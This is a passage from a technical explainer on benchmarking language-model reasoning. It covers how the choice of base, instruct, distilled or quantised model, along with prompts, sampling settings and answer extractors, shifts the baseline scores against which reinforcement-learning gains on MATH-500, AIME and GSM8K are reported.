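| Quantised | 4-bit copy of an instruct model | Usually none; the developer rounds the weights | Compression, or use on small machines |

Alibaba made the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 by fine-tuning the base models on over a million examples and then applying reinforcement learning in two stages. The first stage used fixed pairs of better and worse answers. In the second, the model wrote new answers and a reward model scored them. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, the fine-tuning examples include worked solutions that Alibaba had prepared for its mathematics models. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024)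 lists the training problems of GSM8K and MATH among the sources of those solutions. When Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the model had therefore very likely already been trained on the same problems. A small gain from further training an instruct model may only mean that its developer had already trained it on the same task.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 allow a clean comparison between an instruct and a reasoning version because they share a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3 scored 39.2% on AIME 2024 and R1 scored 79.8%. R1-Zero, trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone, scored 77.9%. But R1-Zero is much worse at following instructions. On IF-Eval, which tests whether answers obey stated constraints, it scored 46.6%, compared with 86.1% for V3 and 83.3% for R1. Evaluating reasoning models also takes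 a lot of compute. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem.

A distilled model learns its reasoning from a teacher model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, roughly half of them mathematics, without reinforcement learning. To test whether small models could learn to reason as well without the teacher, they also trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the version distilled from the same base. Because a distilled model has already learned to reason at length, it is a poor starting point for studying whether reinforcement learning can produce long reasoning, but a reasonable one for studying whether reinforcement learning can improve it.

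Quantisation saves memory by rounding a model's weights. The rounding can change the model's answers, so a quantised model needs its own baseline score. If a study measures the original model at full precision and the trained model at four bits, the difference in scores combines the effects of training and quantisation.

### Five possible baselines from one family

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested all five 7-billion-parameter models with the same evaluation software. The scores below are pass@1 in percent, averaged over three runs for MATH-500 and ten for AIME.

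| Version | Starting point | Training added | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 18 trillion tokens of pretraining | 64.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Over 1 trillion tokens of mathematics | 64.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B | SFT on over 1 million examples, then reinforcement learning | 77.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on about 2.5 million worked solutions and further examples with a Python tool, then reinforcement learning | 82.9 | 15.7 |
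| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on about 800,000 examples, mostly reasoning by a stronger model | 94.1 | 52.3 |

The two base models tie on MATH-500, although one was trained on a trillion more tokens of mathematics. This is probably because Alibaba had already included the data from its mathematics project in the general pretraining. On AIME, the mathematics base model is 17 points ahead of the general one. It also beats its own instruct version there, although the instruct version is the harder baseline on MATH-500.

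The distilled model was also allowed longer answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues cut the mathematics models off at 4,096 tokens, the length Alibaba had trained them on, and gave the others 32,768. Longer answers are part of what the distillation added. When Hugging Face repeated the distillation with 350,000 published reasoning traces, it first had to change how Qwen2.5-Math-7B encodes the position of each token so that the model could train on texts of 32,000 tokens. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* reports scores of 52.7% on AIME 2024 and 89.0% on MATH-500, against 51.3% and 93.5% for DeepSeek's own model in the same test. This suggests that most of the effect comes from R1's reasoning and does not depend on DeepSeek's unpublished set of examples.

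Now suppose that a group has trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a new form of reinforcement learning and wants to know if it worked. Oat-Zero-7B is a real model of this kind. In the same evaluation it scored 79.4% on MATH-500 and 28.0% on AIME 2024. Its lead in percentage points depends on the row it is compared with:

| Oat-Zero-7B compared with | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.8 | +24.7 |
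| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its starting point | +15.1 | +7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +2.3 | +15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | −3.5 | +12.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −14.7 | −24.3 |

Only the second row measures the effect of the training. Using the first row would attribute the effect of Alibaba's trillion tokens of mathematics to the new method, which on AIME would more than triple the apparent gain. The fourth row compares the method with Alibaba's own post-training, which used far more data, so a deficit of 3.5 points does not show that the method is bad. Still, someone who just wants a good seven-billion-weight model for problems like those in MATH-500 can download a better one. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning still outperforms most reinforcement learning from base models, which is true here on MATH-500 but not on AIME 2024.

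The gain from further training also depends on the starting version. The same evaluation includes two models from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied reinforcement learning to both bases. On AIME 2024, the score rose from 3.3% to 14.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 20.7% to 22.7% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qwen2.5-7B gained more but finished lower, so which base looks better depends on whether a paper reports the gain or the final score. On MATH-500, both bases gained about 13 points.

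### What is in a base model

Recent base models have often been trained on text written by instruct models, so the common practice of treating them as blank starting points is mostly wrong. Alibaba used its earlier instruct models to write mathematics, code and factual text for Qwen2.5's pretraining, and filtered that text with other models. For Qwen2.5-Math, it used an instruct model to rewrite existing question-answer pairs and generate new ones. When such a base model solves a problem step by step, it may be reproducing a format it learned from an instruct model's output.

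A developer can also train on such text by accident. Guo and colleagues say they put no synthetic data into the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, but they found that some web pages in the data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They then looked for a base model less exposed to such text to check their claim that reinforcement learning alone can produce advanced reasoning. They chose Qwen2-Math-7B because Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. After about 10,000 training steps, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct.

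This control is good but incomplete. The release date rules out reasoning copied from o1, but not model-written solutions in general, since Qwen2-Math's pretraining included question-answer pairs from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, according to Yang and colleagues. The comparison is also with the instruct version rather than the model that the training started from, so the size of the gain is unknown.

Guo and colleagues had seen no meaningful improvement on AIME in earlier attempts with a different seven-billion-weight model, and they concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model needs a larger one. Qwen2-Math-7B is no larger, so its pretraining probably explains the different result, and a separate experiment supports this.

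### OctoThinker: changing the base before reinforcement learning

In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning method, GRPO. They used moderately difficult mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers per problem with up to 4,096 tokens each. Qwen improved on all the tests, and its correct answers gradually became longer. Llama barely improved and got worse on GSM8K. It tended to state a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it ran out of tokens.

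They then asked whether mid-training could make Llama behave more like Qwen. In each experiment they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens of some mixture and applied the same kind of reinforcement learning afterwards. The differences between mixtures were large:

- Mathematical web text from a collection called MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains from reinforcement learning. FineMath-4plus, another collection of the same kind, led to small ones, and the repetition remained.
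- Replacing a tenth of the web text with short worked solutions made no difference after reinforcement learning, until 1% of general instruction data was added as well.
- Long reasoning examples helped much more, but they made training unstable. Answers suddenly grew longer and scores fell. A more explicit prompt and a length limit that rose in steps from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens fixed most of this.

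The amount of mid-training also mattered. Checkpoints mid-trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better after it.

Wang and colleagues trained the final models on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on one of three versions of a 20-billion-token dataset. Each version contained 30% question-answer data, with long reasoning, short solutions or a mix of the two. Before any reinforcement learning, the base models scored as follows, in percent.

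| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | After 200 billion tokens | Long | Mixed | Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MATH-500 | 7.4 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 30.8 | 31.4 |

After reinforcement learning, the long version performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B, and the other two did slightly worse. The long version had the lowest scores in the last three columns before that training, so someone who picks a base model for reinforcement learning by its benchmark score could easily pick the wrong one.

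The experiment shows that mid-training can close the gap between these two models at this size. It cannot show that Qwen's advantage arose the same way, because Alibaba has not published its data. The long version was also trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so this "base" model is partly distilled. Few groups will prepare their own base model this way, because training a 3-billion-parameter model on 220 billion tokens would take about three months on four A100s.

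### Making sure of the version

Model names don't reliably show which version a model is or which base it came from. DeepSeek's own table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but the name omits "Math", and a model card for AMD hardware, Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the general Qwen2.5-7B instead. DeepSeek's table also lists an instruct model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as the "base model" of the largest distilled version, while the 8B version started from an actual base model. Naming conventions also change between generations. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, but Qwen3-8B is a chat model whose base is Qwen3-8B-Base.

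Qwen3-8B also has a thinking mode, which is on by default and which users can switch off. When a user turns it off, the chat template adds an empty reasoning block to the prompt and the model goes straight to its answer. The same weights therefore have two baseline scores, and readers cannot tell which one a paper measured if it gives only the model's name. If researchers trained the model with the mode off and then tested it with the mode on, they would see a large gain unrelated to the training.

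#### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

A published score sometimes belongs to a model that nobody can download. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" in its launch text, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. That version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

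LMArena, which runs the site, then published more than 2,000 of the votes and the accompanying answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the experimental model wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and LMArena changed its own rules. The released model came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Mark Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview, excerpted in Willison (2025), that it had been relatively easy to tune a version for the top of the leaderboard, and that the released version had no such tuning.

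Meta had also tried many versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, counted 27 private Meta models there in March 2025 alone. If 27 models are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Researchers can avoid this bias by testing the downloaded weights themselves, which is simple but tedious, and using the developer's figure only as a check.

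#### New names for old models

A model with a new name is often built on an existing one. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 21 open-weight reasoning models, including OpenThinker, Bespoke-Stratos, LIMO, DeepScaleR and STILL-3, and give each one's starting point. All 21 descend from Qwen2.5, some by way of DeepSeek's distilled models. A study that tests a method on OpenThinker, LIMO and DeepScaleR has therefore tested it on only one model family.

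If a model's origin is undocumented, its configuration files can help identify it. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, 28 attention heads that share 4 sets of keys and values, and a vocabulary of 151,643 ordinary tokens. A supposedly new model with all of these is very probably a Qwen derivative. The files can't be used to identify a teacher, because a distilled model keeps the architecture of the model it started from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, has a Llama configuration even though its writing resembles DeepSeek-R1's.

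### Which comparisons are valid

| Comparison | What it can establish | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Base model before and after reinforcement learning | The training raised this model's score | That the model learned something absent from its pretraining |
| Instruct model before and after a new method | The method adds to the developer's post-training | How well the method works on a base model |
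| Newly trained model against the developer's instruct model | Which of the two is better to use | Which training method is better, since data and computation differ |
| Distilled model against its starting point | How much the teacher's outputs helped | That a small model can learn this reasoning without a teacher |
| Distilled model before and after reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning adds to the teacher's contribution | That it can produce long reasoning from scratch |
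| One model with thinking on and off | The effect of writing out the reasoning | The effect of the training that taught it to reason |
| Quantised model against the original | The cost of rounding | Anything about a training method |

A paper on reinforcement learning from a base model should compare the trained model with at least two others. Comparing it with the exact starting model shows what the training did, and comparing it with the best instruct version of the same size shows whether anyone would have a reason to use it. If the paper also claims to have made a strong reasoning model, it should also include a distilled model of that size, even though the distilled model will usually score higher.

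## Measuring the starting score on mathematics benchmarks

Five papers report scores of about 49%, 55.4%, 63.6%, 64.3% and 64.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematics base model from the previous section, on problems from the MATH collection. All five groups tested the same weights, so the differences come from how they ran the test. These differences are as large as many of the gains that reinforcement-learning papers report. A study that measured 49% before training and 64% after would report a 15-point improvement, even though another group measured about 64% on the same model before any reinforcement learning.

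### Where the five scores come from

Yang and colleagues at Alibaba, the model's developer, reported the 55.4%. They used the full MATH test set of 5,000 problems and put four worked examples before each question. Developers often use this method, called few-shot prompting, to show base models what an answer should look like.

The other four scores are for MATH-500. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 63.6% before reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% in their re-evaluation, and *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists the model at 64.8%. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest starting score, about 49%.

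Three of the set-ups compare as follows.

| | Yang and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 55.4% | 63.6% | 64.3% |
| Test set | Full MATH | MATH-500 | MATH-500 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Four | None | None |
| Runs | One score | One greedy run | Average of three sampled runs |
| Scoring program | Alibaba's own | Built on Alibaba's | LightEval |

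Full MATH and MATH-500 seem to be about equally hard, so the choice of test set is unlikely to explain the gap between 55.4% and the scores around 64%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 83.6% on full MATH in Alibaba's test and 82.9% on MATH-500 in the test by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The 1.5-billion-parameter instruct version scored 75.8% and 74.7%. Luck in the choice of the 500 problems is also unlikely to explain the gap, because a model that solves 55% of the full set will score within about four points of that on 500 randomly chosen problems 19 times out of 20.

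The scoring program probably explains little, since Zeng and colleagues adapted Alibaba's, so the remaining candidate is the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does much better with a worked example written by a model of the same kind than with Alibaba's official examples. The official examples may therefore have lowered the 55.4% score. But they cannot fully explain the nine-point gap, because the smaller base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, shows a gap of only two points, scoring 49.8% with Alibaba's four examples and 51.7% without examples in the later re-evaluation. The published figures do not explain why the gaps differ. Running both models on both test sets with both prompts would probably settle the question.

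#### The 49 percent

Shao and colleagues used MATH-500 too, so the test set cannot explain why their starting score is 15 points below the others. *One Training Example*, which shares some authors with *Spurious Rewards* and may share its evaluation code, reports a similar starting score of 51.0%. It also reports that about 20% of the model's answers on MATH-500 end in repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A model that repeats itself until it runs out of tokens may never state a final answer, in which case the program marks the problem wrong.

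A rough calculation suggests that repetition could account for the whole gap. If all of the repetitive answers count as wrong, the model's 51.0% score came entirely from the other 80% of answers. Its success rate on those was 51.0/0.8, or 63.8%, almost exactly what the other groups measured. The agreement is partly luck, since models probably repeat themselves more often on hard problems, but the size of the effect is about right.

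Changing the prompt can shift a score by this much. In a blog post, the Spurious Rewards team report that inserting the question into lorem ipsum filler text raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt. The filler prompt also beat the prompts from *SimpleRL-Zoo* and from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" to the question raised the score by 15.0 points, although the model could not run Python.

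If the 49% score was measured with the default prompt, the filler text raises the untrained model's score to about 68%. Training with random rewards, which a later section covers, raised it to about 70%. Filler text doesn't teach mathematics, so the most likely explanation is that the default prompt makes this base model perform well below its ability and that almost any change helps.

It is less clear why the default prompt does so badly. Like the prompt that Zeng and colleagues used, it asks for step-by-step reasoning and a final answer inside the LaTeX command \boxed{}, where the scoring program looks for it. One difference is that Alibaba's default puts this request in the system message, which comes before the user's question, while Zeng and colleagues put it in the question itself. If this explains most of the gap between 49% and 63.6%, moving one sentence changes the score more than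 many training methods do.

### Templates, sampling and token limits

Instruct models need a chat template, but a template can hinder a base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three prompts: a mathematics instruction inside the model's template, the template alone, and the bare question. Instruct models did best with the instruction inside the template and clearly worse with the bare question. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without a template, because they have had no chat training to give the markup meaning.

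Zeng and colleagues had the same problem in training. When they used the full template with weaker base models, the models wrote a lot of irrelevant text and training became unstable. For Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, they switched to a bare "Question" and "Answer" layout followed by "Let's think step by step". A study of several base models may therefore need several prompts, and using one for all of them is not automatically fair.

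Scores also depend on sampling settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and saw scores change by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, a setting that excludes the least probable tokens from the random choice, changed them by up to 8 points. Using different settings for the two models can therefore distort a comparison. In their main results, Zeng and colleagues decoded the base models greedily but sampled from the trained ones at temperature 1.0.

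A lower token limit cuts off more answers before they are finished. DeepSeek's distilled models lose many points when the limit is low, particularly on problems that need long solutions. Zeng and colleagues allowed Qwen2.5-Math-7B 16,000 tokens, but this was of little use because the model's training length was only 4,096. They observed that the model often reached its limit during training. Long worked examples in the prompt leave even fewer of the 4,096 tokens for the answer.

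#### A warning sign on GSM8K

*SimpleRL-Zoo* reports a reasonable-looking starting score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but the same table lists only 65.5% for the model on the much easier GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for the general base model, Qwen2.5-7B. It would be very odd if training on another trillion tokens of mathematics had made the model 23 points worse at grade-school arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues report that the mathematics model scored 91.6% on GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt. Zeng and colleagues' model, tested without examples, scored 90.2% after reinforcement learning. Their table shows a gain of almost 25 points from the training, but there is no gain over the developer's figure. The training may still have been useful to someone who wants answers without giving examples, but the 25-point gain is not good evidence that the model learned grade-school arithmetic.

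This kind of error is easy to catch. If a specialised model does worse in its own subject than the general model it was trained from, or a model scores unexpectedly low on an easy benchmark, researchers should look at the answers before starting training.

### Standardised tests can also be wrong

A baseline from a careful re-evaluation is more reliable than one from a paper promoting a method, but it can still be wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues report a score of 3.3% on MATH-500 for the general base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Zeng and colleagues measured 29.6% for the same model. Alibaba's report on its mathematics models lists the older Qwen2-1.5B, which had less training, at 21.7% on full MATH with four worked examples. The 3.3% score for its successor is therefore almost certainly due to a failure of the test.

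Zeng and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to 59.0%, but their trained model scored only 12.0% in the re-evaluation. The gap is probably due to the prompt format, because they had trained the model with the bare layout rather than a standard chat template. The instruct version, which was trained with the template, reached 57.5% in the same re-evaluation.

Lyu (2026) later had similar trouble with this model in *Same Answer, New Box*, a paper on how scoring programs read answers. Nearly all of the base model's outputs ran to the token limit, and he left the model out of his main result.

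The re-evaluation has another oddity. Its scores for Qwen2.5-7B match those in *SimpleRL-Zoo* to the decimal on all five benchmarks that the two papers share:

| | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, one greedy run | 3.3 | 30.0 | 64.6 | 25.7 | 30.1 |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, average of several runs | 3.3 | 30.0 | 64.6 | 25.7 | 30.1 |

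Separate measurements with different settings would be unlikely to agree this closely. On AIME 2024, Zeng and colleagues also averaged 32 sampled answers per problem and got 0.3%. The two rows appear to share a source, so a researcher should not count them as independent confirmations. The scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B differ between the papers, so this doubt does not apply to the 64.3%.

### The dispute over seven reinforcement-learning papers

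In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay on seven widely shared papers. The seven include three papers that reward a model for its own confidence, the paper on training with one example, and *Spurious Rewards*. The essay compares each paper's starting score with the developer's figure or with the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was much too low, and in quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a better-run test.

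The essay quotes these MATH-500 gains from the first version of *Spurious Rewards*. The last column shows the gain that would remain if the model had started at 64.3% rather than 49% and its score after training were as published.

| What training rewarded | Reported gain | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| The model's own most frequent answer | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 9.3 |
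| Correct answers, with one training problem | 24.4 | 9.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| Any answer in the right format | 16.4 | 1.1 |

More than half of the gain from correct rewards disappears, as does almost all of the gain from format rewards. Lyu quotes a gain of 13.8 points for the format reward in *Spurious Rewards*, which would put the trained model slightly below the re-evaluated baseline.

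Adding a single worked example to the prompt sets an even higher baseline. *One Training Example* reports that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500, and its average over six benchmarks from 22.4% to 37.4%. Training on correct answers is the only method that clearly beats 75.4%, by about two points.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a trained model that gets no examples with an untrained one that gets four is not fully fair. They argue that a method that improves reasoning should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training. This standard is reasonable for a claim about reasoning but too strict for a claim about usefulness, since a user may prefer a model that works without examples.

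#### The objection

A reader of the essay raised a better objection in the comments, which was that the authors had re-measured only one side of each comparison. A better test might add 15 points to every model's score, trained or not, in which case the gains would be real and only the absolute scores would be too low. The reader had at first found the 49% plausible, given Alibaba's own 55.4%. The authors replied that the two numbers come from different test sets, which is true, although the difference in difficulty seems small.

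They agreed that someone should ideally retest all the models in one set-up, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They asked that future papers include each model's individual answers. They also narrowed their claim, saying that if changing the test settings can raise the score, it is doubtful that the training improved reasoning. The reader concluded that the seven papers give too little evidence to be confident in their conclusions, which is weaker than saying the conclusions are wrong. That seems to be the right reading of the essay.

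The Spurious Rewards team later reported that their results held under several prompts, and they now link to trained models, so others can check. Better evidence on the objection already exists for *SimpleRL-Zoo*, because two groups have tested both its starting model and its trained model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores are:

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Zeng and colleagues | 63.6 | 80.2 | 16.6 |
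| MATH-500, Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.3 | 76.9 | 12.6 |
| AIME 2024, Zeng and colleagues, single run | 13.3 | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2024, Zeng and colleagues, average of 32 samples | 8.6 | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues, average of ten runs | 20.7 | 22.7 | 2.0 |

On AIME 2024, the better test more than doubled the base model's average score and left the trained model's about the same. Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the sampling settings for each model, which probably helped the base model more because it performs poorly at a temperature of 1.0. Luck also accounts for part of the difference, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. On MATH-500, most of the gain from training remained. The critics' objection was fair, but for this model it applies mostly to AIME 2024 and much less to MATH-500.

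A low starting score can also distort a comparison between two models. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and its coding variant on problems the models generated themselves. The coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics and the general model 10.9, and the researchers suggest that coding skill may amplify the effect of training. But the coding model started 3.6 points lower and finished only 0.7 points higher. If the prompt suited the coding model less well at the start, most of its extra gain would come from its low starting score.

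### How training changes the format of answers

A program called an answer extractor finds the final answer in the model's text and compares it with the answer key. If training changes where the model writes its answer, the score can rise even though the answers are the same.

Lyu used released models to measure how the method of extracting answers affects the reported gain from training. In one of his examples, Qwen2.5-7B answers a question about a runner's average speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the version trained by Zeng and colleagues puts the letter B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks only the trained model correct. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that extractor. It was 9.8 points on the same outputs with Lyu's own extractor, which accepts a clearly stated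 answer in either form.

He calls the difference the format gain, here 20.8 points. To combine many comparisons, he adds up the format gains and divides by the sum of the reported gains:

format share = Σ (reported gain − gain under the common extractor) / Σ reported gain

Across 46 comparisons, the average gain fell from 22.5 points with a publicly available extractor to 4.0 with Lyu's, a drop of 82%. The comparisons cover four pairs of a base model and its reinforcement-learning successor, all with about seven billion parameters and all from the SimpleRL releases, on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Each comparison showed a clear gain with the public extractor and had enough answers from both models that Lyu's extractor could read. When language models read a sample of the answers in place of his extractor, the drop was 77%.

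The 82% is not the share of all reinforcement-learning gains that is only formatting, and it does not apply to mathematics. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the readable answers from both base and trained models were already in a box, so an extractor that looks for boxes measured almost no format gain. The figure is also not an estimate for the results in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, because Lyu generated new answers with his own prompts and combined tests and extractors that their developers do not use together.

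The format share also depends heavily on the extractor and the model. It was 56% with Alibaba's extractor, which also looks for letters in the text, and 83% and 85% with two extractors that read only boxed answers. On Qwen2.5-32B with a different training recipe, the share was only 2%, because that base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked.

Lyu's result for mathematics is consistent with the evidence that rewarding the format alone gives large gains on MATH-500, because his 96% covers only outputs that contain a readable answer. A better extractor can recover an answer that is in the wrong place, but if the model repeats itself until it reaches the limit, there is no answer to recover, and only a different prompt or more training will help. Such repetition seems to be the larger problem for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *One Training Example* attributes much of its gain to correcting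 format problems of this kind, but it also finds a further improvement that neither format rewards nor worked examples could easily match.

#### An audit with five prompts

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested how much such choices matter outside mathematics. They collected 15 open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters and used the ten instruct models for most of the analysis. Each model answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks under five prompts.

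Moving the instruction away from the text lowered the scores of all five main models by 6 to 47 points on two tests, one asking for the topic of a news item and the other for the sentiment of a sentence. The same change raised or lowered scores on the two reasoning tests by at most about six points. The effect on one type of task is therefore a poor guide to the effect on another. Larger models were not reliably more robust to this change.

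Karmakar and Chatterjee also found an error in their own scoring. When they asked the models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions, average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. Guessing would give 25%, and a score below chance is nearly always a sign of this kind of error. Their program accepted an answer only if the text, or its last line, began with the correct letter, but the models were writing things like "The answer is B". Rescoring the same responses with a program that searched for such phrases raised the average to 76%.

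Another of their results may have a similar cause. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model was by far the most sensitive to the prompt, with a 92-point gap between its best and worst scores on sentence sentiment. Answers to most prompts were limited to 32 tokens, which a reasoning model will often use up before it has finished restating the question.

### A procedure for a fair baseline

The following steps would have caught most of the problems above. They take a few days at most, much less time than training.

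1. **Reproduce the developer's figure.** Use the same test set, worked examples and prompt as the developer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the targets are 55.4% on full MATH and 91.6% on GSM8K. If the result is more than a few points off, find out why before doing anything else.

2. **Set aside problems for choosing the settings.** Trying twenty prompts on MATH-500 and reporting the best one inflates the baseline, just as trying twenty training runs inflates the final score. Zeng and colleagues kept 500 other MATH problems for validation, which is enough for this purpose.

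3. **Tune the untrained model as carefully as the trained one.** Try it with and without the chat template, with no worked examples and with a few, and at several temperatures. Researchers usually adjust these things for the trained model without noticing, because they fix the prompt at the start and training then adapts the model to it. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them the same across benchmarks.

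4. **Allow enough tokens.** Count how many answers reach the limit, and raise it until the score stops improving or the model reaches the longest text it can handle. If many answers still run to the limit, look for repetition, because a higher limit will not fix that.

5. **Read the failures.** Take about 50 answers that the program marked wrong from each model, and sort them into wrong answers, correct answers that the program missed, and texts without a final answer.

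6. **Freeze the settings and run the test.** After this point, a change for one model requires a new run of the other. Publish the exact prompts, the scoring program and all the answers, so that others can score them again.

To see why step 5 matters, suppose the untrained model solves 255 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, or 51%. The researcher reads 50 of the 245 failures and finds that 20 have no final answer. At that rate, about 98 of the failures probably lack a final answer, which is nearly 20% of the test. Training that only teaches the model to finish its answers could therefore raise the score by 10 points or more.

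Step 3 leaves a choice open. The two models can share one prompt, or each can have the prompt that suits it best. A shared prompt shows what a user would notice after replacing one model with the other. Separate prompts are better for a claim about ability, because they remove the advantage of having been trained on a particular format. It is best to report both, which takes four scores:

| | Prompt used in training | Best prompt for this model |
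|---|---|---|
| Before training | A | B |
| After training | C | D |

C − A is the gain most papers report, and D − B is the gain when both models have a suitable prompt. If C − A is 25 points and D − B is 5, the training mostly taught the model to handle the prompt. If both gains are about 25 points, the reader's objection to Chandak and colleagues holds, and the low baseline did not matter much.

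### When the baseline is a training recipe

A new training method often has to outperform an existing one, in which case the baseline is a model trained with the existing method. Its score can then be wrong because of problems in the training code as well as problems with the prompt.

One useful baseline is a copy of the model trained only for format. A researcher who wants to show that a method teaches mathematics can reward this copy for any boxed answer, right or wrong, and measure how much of the method's gain it achieves. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the copy achieved about half the gain. Lyu also describes an experiment in which Wang and Heckel (2026) first adapted every model, including the base models, to the benchmark's format and style. The gap between several fine-tuned models and their base models then largely disappeared.

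Another common baseline is the standard recipe of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Newer mixed-policy methods learn from example answers and the model's own attempts at the same time. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods*, from April 2026, argues that earlier comparisons favoured the newer methods because software bugs had weakened the standard recipe. A working version of the standard recipe outperformed them. This kind of error is harder to find than a bad prompt because the weakened model still trains, improves and gives sensible answers.

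Bugs are not the only way to weaken a recipe. Zeng and colleagues tested whether SFT helps before reinforcement learning, using Mistral-Small-24B and a general collection of chat examples. The more SFT they did, the worse the model was after reinforcement learning:

| SFT steps before reinforcement learning | Average over six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6 |
| 10 | 48.2 |
| 20 | 44.6 |
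| 200 | 38.9 |
| 4,000 | 34.0 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best directly on a base model. But their experiment used one learning rate for the SFT and the same reinforcement-learning settings as for the base models, and the chat examples had little to do with mathematics. A second experiment with short mathematical solutions gave a similar result. Neither experiment tested long written reasoning, which had worked very well in DeepSeek's distilled models and which Zeng and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy. Their results are good evidence against the older habit of starting with short example answers, but only weak evidence against SFT in general.

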